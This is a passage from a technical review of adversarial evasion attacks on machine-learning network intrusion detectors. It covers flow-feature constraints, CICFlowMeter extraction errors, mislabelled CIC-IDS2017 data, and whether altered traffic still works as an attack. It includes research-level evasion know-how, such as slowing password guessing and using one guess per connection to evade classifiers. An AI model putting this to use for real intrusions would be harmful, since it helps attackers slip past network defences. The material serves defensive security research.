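Compromised devices can also run the attack software themselves. *The Role of Learning in Attacking Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tested small learned programs that choose evasive changes on such a device. They needed as little as 5.72 milliseconds and 0.52 megabytes of memory to craft an attack, so even modest hardware could run them. Their highest success rate was 48.9%, across tests that included attackers with full knowledge of the detector.

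## Flow features depend on one another

Even an attacker who controls a feature cannot set its value independently, because many features depend on one another. Researchers have measured how often altered feature vectors break these relationships, and some have tested whether attacks still work when the vectors must preserve them.

### The rules a real flow obeys

| Dependency | Example of a rule | Example of a violation |
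|---|---|---|
| Identity | Forward total = forward packets × forward mean | 5 packets, a mean of 80 bytes and a total of 300 bytes |
| Ordering | Minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum | A mean gap of 1.2 seconds and a longest gap of 0.95 seconds |
| Whole numbers and limits | Packet counts are whole numbers; a packet's time-to-live is at most 255 | 5.3 packets; a time-to-live of 257 |
| Compatibility | Only TCP flows have TCP flags | A UDP flow with a SYN flag |
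| Correlation | Longer flows usually contain more packets | None, since exceptions are unusual but possible |

Suppose an attack on the example flow raises the forward mean from 60 to 80 bytes but leaves the forward total at 300. Five packets with a mean of 80 bytes would total 400 bytes, so no such flow exists. Changing the number of packets would not help, because a total of 300 and a mean of 80 would require 3.75 packets. The client might get down to four by putting both requests in one packet, but the mean would then be 75 and the forward maximum would rise from 200 to 300 bytes.

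A feature identity is an exact equation, so changing its terms independently almost always breaks it. If an attack raises both the duration and the byte rate of the example flow by 10%, the vector contains a rate of 419 bytes per second, but 800 bytes over 2.31 seconds is 346 bytes per second.

Checking an identity between features requires the extractor's own definitions. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) defines the average gap between packets as the flow's duration divided by its number of packets. For the example flow, this gives 2.10 / 9, or about 0.23 seconds. The earlier calculation gave 0.26 seconds because it divided by eight, the number of gaps between nine packets. A check that used a different definition from the extractor's would reject genuine flows.

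A feature vector can satisfy the ordering minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum and still be impossible. Suppose five forward packets have a minimum payload of 0 bytes, a maximum of 200, a mean of 30 and a total of 150. The mean lies between the minimum and the maximum, and 5 × 30 = 150. But the maximum implies that one packet carries 200 bytes, which is more than the total for all five. With that minimum and maximum, the mean of five packets must be between 40 and 160 bytes.

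Researchers sometimes make limits and compatibility rules too strict. Alhussien and colleagues give a DNS lookup over TCP and a TCP window value above 255 as examples of invalid traffic, but both can occur. DNS uses TCP when an answer is too long for UDP. The window field in a TCP header can hold values up to 65,535, though a limit of 255 may suit the way one dataset records the window.

Alhussien and colleagues include correlations in their validity rules. One rule preserves linear relationships that regression finds between features, and another keeps each altered feature's mean and standard deviation close to their original values. A flow can break these rules and still exist. For example, a client that uploads a large file sends far more data than it receives, which reverses the usual pattern of web browsing. The researchers argue that an attacker should match the statistics of benign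 traffic to look legitimate. That makes sense against a detector that looks for outliers, but a test that forbids every unusual flow may exclude some that an attacker could send.

In experiments on UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, these rules significantly affected the success of white-box attacks. Because the rules combine true constraints with correlations, the result does not show how much of the effect came from excluding impossible flows.

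### How often attacks break the rules

In an early study, *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020), Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues examined the altered records as well as the detector's errors. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, an old but popular benchmark whose records include features such as the protocol, the service and whether a user logged in. They then attacked the model with FGSM and several other standard methods.

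FGSM reduced the share of attacks detected from 75.1% to 24.9%, but every altered record was invalid. One reason was one-hot encoding, the format researchers usually use to give categories to a neural network. Each possible service has its own column, with a 1 for the service in use and a 0 for the others. FGSM shifted every column by 0.1, so a connection could belong partly to Telnet, a remote login service, and partly to IRC, a chat service. It also produced fractional values in yes-or-no fields and proportions greater than 1.

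Attacks that changed fewer features did better but still broke many rules. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which targets the most influential features, changed only about two per record, but about 67% of its records contained a fractional value in a yes-or-no feature. Merzouk and colleagues deliberately left the attack software's settings largely at their defaults and did not restrict features to their normal ranges. A simple limit would have prevented some of the out-of-range values.

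Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, returned to NSL-KDD with seven attacks and found that up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. The seven were FGSM, PGD, JSMA and four others:

- the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps;
- DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the label changes;
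- the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which balances a small change against a confident error;
- zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

The researchers altered only malicious records, then passed them through a filter. The filter converted yes-or-no features to whole numbers and required each record to have exactly one protocol. For TCP records, it also checked that the service and connection flag were compatible with TCP. The paper discusses dependencies among durations, bytes and packet counts, but the published filter does not check any arithmetic relationship between them. A filter that checked these relationships could have rejected more records.

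C&W produced the fewest invalid records. Grini and colleagues considered JSMA the most practical attack because it changes only a few features. They considered FGSM, PGD and BIM less suitable because they change all of them.

The researchers then tested whether changes computed on one neural network also fooled seven other classifiers. The table shows some of the attacks' severity scores before and after the researchers removed the invalid records. A higher score means a more damaging attack.

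| Classifier | PGD, before → after | C&W, before → after | JSMA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 53.8 → 1.7 | 35.8 → 25.6 | 36.3 → 25.6 |
| Random forest | 48.0 → 4.3 | 39.2 → 31.4 | 41.6 → 4.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.4 → 0.9 | 35.3 → 25.8 | 35.4 → 44.1 |
| Convolutional network | 54.4 → 0.2 | 8.5 → 1.9 | 23.8 → 10.0 |

Filtering lowered severity in 41 of the 42 combinations of classifier and attack. PGD almost stopped working, but C&W remained fairly effective against the simpler classifiers. The one exception was JSMA, which became more severe against the nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a record by its similarity to training records. Removing records can raise the severity score only if the score after filtering is a rate among the remaining records, so the scores before and after filtering probably describe different sets of records.

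When Grini and colleagues computed the changes on a convolutional network instead, four of the attacks produced no valid records. They interpret this as a sign that more complex models are more robust. However, these attacks computed changes without applying the rules, and the filter then discarded any records that broke them. A different search might have found valid records that fooled the same model.

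This also limits what we can conclude about real attackers from the 80.3% figure. Many of the violations come from changing columns that encode a category, and an attack can avoid them by leaving those columns unchanged. In *Subverting Network Intrusion Detection*, Teuffenbach, Piatkowska and Smith (2020) had already designed their search to account for how difficult each feature is to change. Their attacks succeeded against neural-network detectors on two benchmark datasets, but they too modified only features.

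An attack can follow some rules about flow features and still produce features that contradict each other. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* keeps packet and byte counts as whole numbers, prevents negative values, and limits retransmitted bytes to the total number of bytes. But its attack moves flows towards the benign average, which does not preserve ratios such as bytes per second. For example, a flow of 800 bytes in 2 seconds has a rate of 400 bytes per second, and a flow of 1,200 bytes in 1 second has a rate of 1,200. The midpoint between them has 1,000 bytes, a duration of 1.5 seconds and a rate of 800 bytes per second, but sending 1,000 bytes in 1.5 seconds gives a rate of about 667.

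The attack cut the F1 score of XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, from 0.997 to 0.619 when it moved the features 20% of the way to the average. A language model trained on the same features scored 0.968 at that point. Neither result shows what would happen with real packets.

### Enforcing the rules during the attack

Zaro tests more directly whether the broken identities matter, by comparing the same attacks with and without them enforced. The experiment uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, from which Zaro also removed duplicate flows. The four detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional neural network (1D-CNN) and an FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables of data.

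Zaro set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of benign flows, and repeated the experiment five times with different random samples. Before any changes, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of attack flows. The attack flows covered denial of service from one source or many, port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and attacks on websites.

The 42 features that could be changed were mainly forward packet sizes and timing, duration, and rates over the whole flow. Zaro first put the features on a logarithmic scale and divided each by its standard deviation σ. On that scale, a change of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by e^(εσ), where x is the original value, which makes the budgets easier to interpret as factors.

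The table gives the lowest detection rate any of Zaro's main attacks achieved at each budget before the identities were enforced. The factor is the median across the 42 features.

| Budget ε | Typical factor | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
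| 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

Zaro considers changes up to ε = 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls packet sizes and sending rates, and treats ε = 0.5 as a stress test. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Even at ε = 0.5, the 1D-CNN detected 96.7% of randomly altered flows, so its collapse under attack depended on the direction of the changes, not just their size.

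SimBA, the most damaging attack on the neural networks, raises or lowers one feature at a time by ε and keeps the change if the malicious score falls. It can miss weaknesses in a decision tree, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Zaro therefore added a search that tries values on both sides of those thresholds. This search produced the lowest figures for the tree-based models at the two larger budgets.

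Denial-of-service flows make up most of the test set, so the overall detection rates mainly reflect those attacks. When Zaro gave every attack family equal weight, worst-case detection at budgets up to 0.2 fell to 84.7% for the 1D-CNN and 88.4% for the FT-Transformer, but stayed above 99% for both tree-based models. The neural networks were weakest on botnet traffic and attacks on websites.

Testing on later traffic also lowered detection rates somewhat. After training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows, the 1D-CNN detected 80.3% of altered flows in the worst case and the tree-based models about 98%. Zaro did not repeat this test with the FT-Transformer. On a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest detected 99.8% of altered flows, XGBoost 99.1% and the 1D-CNN 96.3%, again at budgets up to 0.2.

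These first attacks already followed several rules. After each change, Zaro rounded counts to whole numbers, brought values back within the range seen in training, and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order. The attacks never changed protocols or TCP flags, which prevented the category errors common in NSL-KDD.

Zaro then checked eight identities that hold for every unaltered flow in the test set, including the byte-rate equation. Averaged over the identities, 74% to 93% of altered flows broke an identity involving a changed feature, depending on the attack and budget. The share that broke at least one identity must be at least as high as this average. Even at ε = 0.05, the average was 74% to 81%, because a small error is enough to break an exact equation.

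Finally, Zaro reran the main attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. The detection rates hardly changed.

| Detector | Worst case up to ε = 0.2, before → after enforcement | SimBA at ε = 0.5, before → after enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% → 99.8% | 99.8% → 99.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.8% → 99.8% | 99.3% → 99.4% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% → 94.3% | 18.7% → 20.7% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% → 93.2% | 66.7% → 65.6% |

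Enforcing the identities did not systematically protect the detectors. At ε = 0.5, it made no statistically significant difference. At smaller budgets, it made the worst attack somewhat weaker against the 1D-CNN and slightly stronger against the FT-Transformer. The random forest and XGBoost figures up to ε = 0.2 differ slightly from those in the previous table because Zaro did not repeat the threshold search.

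Zaro did not test why enforcing the identities made so little difference. One possible explanation is that identities can amplify changes as well as restrict them. If an attacker doubles the total bytes and halves the duration, the byte rate rises fourfold. Recalculating the rate might then help the attacker more than the original changes did.

Grini and colleagues removed invalid records after the attack had finished, which partly explains why their results look much worse for attackers than Zaro's. Zaro corrected each vector during the search, so the attack could use the corrected values to choose the next change. The two experiments also enforced different rules on different datasets, so their figures do not measure the same effect.

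Zaro's corrected vectors are still lists of feature values rather than packets. Eight equations cannot capture every relationship between 82 features, and a vector can pass sensible checks yet remain impossible, as in the example of a 200-byte packet in a 150-byte total. Some of the 42 features, such as the byte rate and the packet-size statistics for the whole flow, also depend partly on the victim's replies. Zaro argues that limiting the attacker to forward features would weaken the attacks and raise detection rates.

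### What an invalid example proves

An impossible vector is not evidence of a real evasion, but ruling it out does not make the detector safe, because a valid vector may lie close by. In the running example, the client can reach a forward mean of 80 bytes by raising the total to 400. The detector might label that flow benign too, but this would have to be tested.

Although loose rules weaken evidence of an evasion, they can strengthen evidence of robustness. Zaro's exact search on the tree-based models enforced whole numbers and orderings but not the identities, so it considered many impossible vectors as well as the possible ones. For at least 99.8% of the flows tested at ε = 0.2, it proved that no vector within the limits could evade the random forest. For XGBoost, the figure rounds to 100.0%. Adding more rules could only remove candidates, so no real flow within those limits could evade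 detection in these cases either.

An ordinary attack that fails is much weaker evidence that a model is robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that the ZOO attack barely affected XGBoost on HIKARI-2021, a dataset of encrypted traffic. The model's accuracy, averaged over perturbation budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, was 99.7%. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the model's error, reduced the average to 43.8%. ZOO failed because it estimates slopes from tiny changes to the input, and the output of XGBoost's decision trees is flat between thresholds.

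The same paper reports that a random forest's accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell almost to zero under Square Attack at budgets above 0.167, in sharp contrast to Zaro's results. Square Attack could change every feature, including the protocol and service, which the researchers had converted to numbers. The datasets and scaling also differ, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the apparent weakness came from impossible flows.

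For the neural networks, Zaro also used searches that could miss an evasive vector, so the networks may be less robust than the measured rates suggest. The detection rates at ε = 0.5 stayed low after Zaro enforced the identities, but they may understate robustness to real attacks because no one has produced packets that match the evasive vectors.

A detector that strongly resists altered versions of known attacks can still miss unfamiliar ones. Zaro retrained each detector without one attack family and then tested it on that family. On average across the six families, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unfamiliar flows and XGBoost 40.2%. The neural networks detected fewer, with 25.8% for the 1D-CNN and 22.8% for the FT-Transformer. When trained without port scans, XGBoost detected only about 10% of them.

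## Flow extractors make errors and disagree with each other

Flow extractors compute every feature value discussed so far, and tests of evasion usually assume that their output is correct. Much of the research relies on one extractor, CICFlowMeter. Wu et al. (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, call its feature set the de facto standard for flow-based detection. When researchers later compared CICFlowMeter's records with the original packets, they found connections split in two, miscalculated features, and records labelled as attacks that contained no attack.

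### How CICFlowMeter splits a connection

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined CICFlowMeter's source code and the packet captures behind CIC-IDS2017. The error with the largest effect was that CICFlowMeter closed a TCP connection's record at the first FIN flag, so the remaining packets opened a new record. A FIN flag means only that its sender has finished transmitting, and a normal connection closes once both sides have sent one.

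In the example flow, the client sends its FIN at 2.00 seconds and the server at 2.05. The faulty rule splits this one connection into two records.

| Feature | Whole connection | First record | Remnant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Duration (seconds) | 2.10 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Total payload (bytes) | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Byte rate (bytes per second) | 381 | 400 | 0 |
| Forward mean payload (bytes) | 60 | 75 | 0 |

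Both records receive the original flow's label. If the client was delivering an exploit, the remnant appears in the dataset as a second attack, although it contains only a FIN and an ACK with no payload. The rule also raises the main record's forward mean by 25%, even though the traffic is unchanged.

These remnants, which Engelen and colleagues call "TCP appendices", made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset and about half of the flows in several attack categories. When the researchers rejoined the split connections, the number of flows from password-guessing attacks on FTP, a file-transfer protocol, fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

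CICFlowMeter also ignored the RST flag, which aborts a connection, so a later connection between the same addresses and ports could be recorded as part of the aborted one. When a remnant of a connection timed out, the tool sometimes recorded the next flow with its two directions swapped. The attacker's packets would then count towards the backward features. Because the dataset's labels depended on direction, some attack flows could also be labelled benign.

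Other faults affected individual features. In the notes to their corrected version of the tool, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen report that the features for active and idle time, which should measure how long a flow was busy or silent, contained absolute timestamps instead. The tool also miscounted the PSH and URG flags in each direction. PSH asks the receiver to pass data on promptly, and URG marks data as urgent.

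In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) found 34 miscalculated features in the published CIC-IDS2017 files, 23 of which were still wrong in the version of the extractor they downloaded in 2021. The extractor had swapped the SYN count with the PSH count, and the FIN count with the URG count. The feature named for the server's initial TCP window held its last value. Eleven features were wrong because the extractor used whole-number division, which discards fractions.

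The tool also counted each flow's first packet twice when it calculated packet-length statistics. In the example, that packet is a SYN with no payload, so this error alone would lower the mean payload per packet from 800 / 9, or about 89 bytes, to 800 / 10 = 80 bytes. Multiplying 80 by the true count of nine packets gives 720 bytes instead of 800. A filter that required the mean times the packet count to equal the total payload would reject this record, even though it came from a real connection.

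### Attack records without an attack

The dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time, so any flow between an attacker and a victim during a staged attack counted as malicious, whatever it contained. But every attack in the dataset except port scans had to send data over an established connection to do anything. Engelen and colleagues therefore labelled attack flows with no forward payload "attempted". The table shows the effect on four categories.

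| Attack | Original flows | After rejoining connections | After setting aside "attempted" flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing on a website | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |

The empty flows had different causes. The web attacks made most of their attempts through a few connections and left many others unused. The botnet's control server rejected about two-thirds of connections from infected machines. Slowhttptest, which sends requests very slowly, seems to have brought down the server, which then could not answer new connections. These last flows belong to a successful attack, but a detector that examines each flow separately cannot link them to it. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset's traffic records.

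Even flows with a payload may not contain a working attack. The denial-of-service tool Hulk was supposed to make the server hold connections open for about two minutes, but the version used for CIC-IDS2017 signalled the server to close them. Engelen and colleagues concluded that the attack was ineffective and that researchers could not use this category as intended. The category still has 158,469 flows in their corrected dataset, more than any other attack except port scanning.

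Hulk may not be the only such case. *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, 2023) cites evidence that the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and four other public datasets mostly fail against well-configured servers. An evasion test that starts with a flow from one of these attacks cannot show that the altered traffic still carries out the attack, because the original traffic may not have done so.

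Later studies found errors that the first correction had missed. Lanvin and colleagues' *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports misordered packets, duplicated packets and unlabelled attacks. Their corrected version identifies about 64,000 port-scan flows from the Thursday of the capture that both the original dataset and Engelen's version had labelled benign. Rosay and colleagues noticed the same suspicious traffic but could not reliably separate it from benign traffic, so they discarded all of that afternoon's traffic.

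*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) documents further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including errors in how the creators staged the attacks and labelled the flows. According to the notes to the study's accompanying code, *CNS2022 Code*, one capture file in the 2018 dataset contains the previous day's traffic and creates duplicate flows.

Rosay and colleagues found signs of the same faults in all five of the institute's datasets made with CICFlowMeter. *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (Pinto, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) lists three newer datasets whose creators still used the tool. Some researchers, including Zaro, have switched to corrected data. Zaro also removed flows with conflicting labels.

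### The same packets under different extractors

Even after the errors are fixed, there is no single correct set of flows, because extractors follow different rules about when a record ends. Several teams have reprocessed the CIC-IDS2017 packets, and their results for two attacks are shown below.

| Extractor | When a TCP record ends | FTP password guessing | Slowhttptest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICFlowMeter, original | First FIN, or 120-second timeout | 7,938 | 5,499 |
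| CICFlowMeter, corrected by Engelen | FINs from both sides, a reset, or 120-second timeout | 3,973 | 1,742 |
| LycoSTand | First FIN or reset, with leftover packets discarded, or timeout | 4,003 | 4,866 |
| NFStream, flag rule on | First FIN or reset, 60 idle seconds, or 120 seconds in total | 7,963 | 2,732 |
| NFStream, flag rule off | 60 idle seconds, or 120 seconds in total | 3,992 | 2,727 |
| HERA | A new record every 60 seconds while the flow is active | 4,003 | 8,995 |

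Rosay and colleagues wrote LycoSTand to replace CICFlowMeter. After a connection's first FIN or reset, LycoSTand discards any further packets until a SYN opens a new connection. This avoids remnant flows, but it also loses any data the other side sends after the first FIN.

Pekar and Jozsa (2024) produced the two NFStream versions for *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* by running the extractor with and without the rule that ends a flow at the first FIN or reset. The rule nearly doubled the number of FTP password-guessing flows but barely changed the number of Slowhttptest flows. HERA produced more Slowhttptest flows than any other extractor, probably in part because its 60-second interval split slow connections into several records.

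Some of the differences in the table have causes other than the extractors. Engelen's version and the NFStream versions do not count attack flows without a payload as attacks, which lowers their Slowhttptest totals. The researchers also used different labelling procedures, and some removed duplicate packets first.

Pekar and Jozsa found new problems in Engelen's corrected version of CICFlowMeter. Some flows contained more than 100 FIN or RST flags, because the tool kept updating a record after marking it as finished, until the timeout expired or a new SYN arrived. Some features still had negative values, which are impossible for quantities such as the gap between packets.

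They also question whether the corrected rule suits research on real networks. They argue that commercial flow meters typically end a record at the first FIN or reset, even though TCP allows the connection to continue after a FIN. If so, a dataset that follows TCP closely may resemble the output of deployed equipment less than the faulty original does in this respect. Pekar and Jozsa describe the original CICFlowMeter as ending flows at resets too, whereas Engelen's and Rosay's teams both found that it ignored them. These accounts may disagree because the tool has had many versions, and the one that produced the published files is no longer available.

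CICFlowMeter also lacks the standard active timeout, whose length determines how many records a long connection produces. In an example from *On the Impact of Flow Monitoring Configuration* (2020), a ten-minute connection produces ten records with an active timeout of one minute and two records with a timeout of five minutes.

Other comparisons show similar disagreements. *ConCap* (2025), which presents a tool for generating attack traffic, ran the same attacks on a simulated network and a real one. The number of flows always matched when the same extractor processed both captures, but CICFlowMeter and Argus, the program HERA uses, build flows by different rules. *Exploring Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) processed identical captures with CICFlowMeter, Argus and Zeek, and obtained three feature sets that differed in size and structure. An attack computed on one feature set may have no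 direct equivalent in another.

Replacing CICFlowMeter may remove its particular faults without making the measurements exact. SimpleWeb's *NetFlow Data Artifacts* describes tests of six flow exporters for measurement errors such as invalid byte counts and unexpected behaviour when records expire.

### How much the faults affect detection

Random forests often perform similarly whether they are trained on the original data or on versions that correct these errors. Pekar and Jozsa trained and tested a random forest separately on five versions of CIC-IDS2017: the original, Engelen's and Lanvin's corrections, and the two made with NFStream. When the forest had to name the type of attack, its accuracy was at least 98% on every day in every version.

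The main exception was when the forest only had to separate attacks from benign traffic. It detected 77% of attacks in Tuesday's flows from the original dataset, compared with more than 99.8% in the other four versions. Selecting 15 features raised detection on the original data to 99.7%, which nearly closed the gap. Rosay and colleagues also found little change for random forests, whose accuracy rose from 99.90% to 99.96% with LycoSTand.

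However, large changes in small categories can leave the overall score almost unchanged. In Engelen's experiments, a random forest's weighted average F1 score stayed at 0.99, while its F1 score on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Most of that improvement came from relabelling the "attempted" flows. Rejoining the split connections had lowered the score to 0.53.

The forest scored high partly because it had learned shortcuts that work well on a test set made in the same way as the training set. It distinguished remnants of different attacks mainly by four features, including header length and the initial TCP window. These features differed because of the attack tools, not because of anything malicious in the packets. The forest also treated resets as a sign of botnet traffic because so many of the botnet's connections had failed.

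Other classifiers depended more on the extractor. When Rosay and colleagues used LycoSTand, the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with linear boundaries, rose from 88.1% to 96.6%, and its false alarm rate fell from about 22% to 6%. Pekar and Jozsa also tested naive Bayes, which treats features as independent. On Tuesday's traffic, its F1 score was 0.97 with NFStream's flag rule off and 0.11 with it on, while the random forest scored above 0.99 in both cases. Both tests used the same packets and differed only in the rule for ending flows, but that rule also changed the number of flows in each class.

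Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues (2024) report a larger effect on random forests in *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems*. When they processed three days of CIC-IDS2017 with HERA, the average F1 score across classes rose from 84.2% to 98.4%. This average weights rare and common attacks equally, so small categories affect it more than they affect Pekar and Jozsa's accuracy figures. The models used only ten features, all related to timing, and four of these described active time, which Engelen and colleagues had found to be faulty in CICFlowMeter. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit for a detector with a wider choice of features.

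Pinto and Vitorino's team found an even larger rise in accuracy on UNSW-NB15, from 77.9% to 97.7%, but part of the rise may come from a change in the mix of traffic. Benign flows made up 78% of the original records and 93% of HERA's. If the test sets had the same proportions, a program that labelled everything benign would have raised its accuracy from 78% to 93%. The average F1 score, which is less affected by the mix, rose from 49.4% to 60.5%.

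The results for random forests are good evidence that a classifier can tolerate many faults in its data. But in all these experiments, the researchers trained and tested each model on flows from the same extractor, and nobody tried to evade it. A faulty feature can still separate the classes if the training and test data have the same fault. Pekar and Jozsa warn that high scores may hide poor data. Stable detection scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an evasive change would work on real traffic.

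### Consequences for evasion results

A feature-space attack may succeed by changing a number that has no meaning on the network. Eight features in the published CIC-IDS2017 files are always zero because of calculation errors. If an attack sets one of them to a positive value, no sequence of packets could make that version of the extractor produce the same value. Changing an idle-time feature that encodes a timestamp would alter the flow's apparent date instead of the length of a pause. The dataset's creators ran different attacks at different times, so a classifier could have learned part of their schedule, and changing the timestamp could fool it by disrupting this clue.

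An evasion method can also appear to succeed by changing the classifier's verdict on flows that were never malicious. Suppose a test set has 1,000 records labelled as attacks, but half of them are harmless remnants of split connections. If the method changes the verdict on 400 remnants and 50 real attack flows, its reported success rate is 45%, but its success rate on real attacks is only 10%.

The bias can also go the other way. Engelen and colleagues found that, in some categories, the forest was more likely to classify remnants correctly than ordinary attack flows. If remnants are also harder to disguise, including them would make the detector look more robust than it is. To correct a published evasion rate, someone would need to know which records were altered successfully and then find the packets behind them, but Catillo and colleagues note the lack of a tool for tracing flow records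 back to packets.

The original Thursday data labels tens of thousands of port scans as benign. A detector trained on it might classify an altered scan as benign because the scan resembles these mislabelled examples. The evasion would then depend on the labelling errors and might not work against a detector trained on other data.

Even a change that works on real packets may be lost when the target's extractor computes the flow's features. Suppose an attacker lowers the byte rate of the example flow by adding a 70-second pause before the second request. An extractor with a 120-second timeout keeps the connection as one record, with a duration of 72.10 seconds and a rate of about 11 bytes per second. An extractor with a 60-second idle timeout splits it into two records.

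| Record | Packets | Duration (seconds) | Payload (bytes) | Byte rate (bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120-second timeout, whole connection | 9 | 72.10 | 800 | 11 |
| 60-second idle timeout, first part | 4 | 0.20 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 60-second idle timeout, second part | 5 | 1.10 | 100 | 91 |

The first part now has a byte rate about nine times that of the original flow, although the attacker wanted to lower it. The attacker would not learn this from a surrogate model trained on CICFlowMeter records. To predict the features accurately, an attacker would need to know the target's extractor, its version and its timeout settings, as well as something about the classifier. An attack that works across a wide range of settings would require less of this knowledge.

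Errors in the extractor that an organisation uses may also help an attacker. An extractor that splits one connection into two records may divide the evidence of an attack between them, and neither record might look malicious alone. One that swaps the directions of a connection could count the attacker's own packets in the backward features, which the defender believed the attacker could not change. These possibilities are inferences from documented faults, since the studies of CICFlowMeter did not test whether an attacker could exploit them.

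A realistic test would therefore use the same extractor and settings as the system under attack, including any faults. Corrected datasets are better for learning what malicious traffic looks like, but a detector that gets its records from a commercial meter may never receive flows built the same way.

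## The disguised traffic must still do the attacker's work

Even if an attacker sends real packets, the target's extractor computes the planned features and the detector labels the flow benign, the attacker gains nothing unless the flow still carries out the attack. Many papers assume that it does if the altered traffic looks legitimate, but valid packets don't guarantee a working connection, and neither guarantees a successful attack.

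### Valid packets, working connections and successful attacks

Suppose the 200-byte request in the example flow carries an exploit, an input that triggers a flaw in the server's software. The table shows the effects of four possible changes.

| Change to the request | Are the packets valid? | Does the connection work? | Does the exploit work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content, but the old checksum (a number that lets the receiver detect damage) | No | No, the server discards the packet | No |
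| A sequence number outside the range the server expects | Yes | No, the server ignores the data | No |
| Exploit cut to 150 bytes | Yes | Yes, the server returns an ordinary error | No |
| Request sent half a second later | Yes | Yes | Probably |

An attacker only needs the attack to succeed, and not every attack needs valid packets or a working connection. A port scan can reveal that a port is open before any connection is complete, and some denial-of-service attacks use malformed packets, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes.

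It is hardest to check whether the disguised traffic still carries out the attack. A program can find invalid packets in a capture file, but testing whether the connection still works requires a server that responds, and testing an exploit requires a server with the flaw it targets. A capture file isn't enough for these tests because the recorded replies don't change when a researcher alters the requests.

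Even a good validity check can fail to show whether altered traffic would still carry out the attack. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), Espindola, Santin and colleagues attacked a neural network that detected 4,788 denial-of-service records from UNSW-NB15. They then checked whether the altered records preserved eight relationships, such as agreement between two separate counts of total bytes. With the largest changes allowed, using PGD to alter volume features let 3,895 records evade detection, and all but one of these broke at least one relationship. Using FGSM to alter timing features let 2,942 evade detection, and only 58 of these broke at least one.

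The timing attack looks far more realistic by this measure, but seven of the eight checks concern only packet lengths and byte totals, which the attack did not change. The checks also cannot show whether a flood with the new timing would still overload a server. Espindola and colleagues conclude that a claim of real vulnerability also needs evidence that the modified traffic still works as an attack.

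### What each attack needs

An attacker can change the packets as long as the attack still achieves its goal. The definition of evasion in *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge and colleagues, 2026) allows any alternative set of actions that reaches the same goal from the machines the attacker already controls. A broad goal, such as finding a server's open ports, leaves more alternatives than a narrow one, such as finding them within a minute.

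**Exploit delivery** depends mainly on the content of the request. The vulnerable program must receive particular bytes in a particular order, so the request has a minimum size. The attacker can usually delay the request or send harmless ones before and after it. But timing matters more for flaws that appear only when two requests arrive almost together, and a server may close a connection that stays idle too long.

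**Password guessing** requires complete login attempts and answers that the attacker can read, but the attacker can choose the pace. A list of 10,000 passwords takes 2.8 hours at one guess per second and about a week at one per minute. The slower pace may help if the server locks accounts after repeated failures.

Verkerken and colleagues tested another kind of flexibility that attackers have when guessing passwords over SSH, a protocol for remote login. They trained classifiers on an attack that made several guesses per connection, until the server closed the connection, which by default happens after six failures. They then ran the same tool with a setting that opened a new connection for every guess. Before the change, every classifier detected at least 99% of the attack's flows. The table shows how many each classifier detected afterwards.

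| Classifier | CIC-IDS2017, trained on this attack only | CIC-IDS2017, trained on all attacks | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, trained on this attack only | Home network, trained on this attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 22.4% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 49.0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 98.6% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 49.0% |
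| Neural network | 0% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

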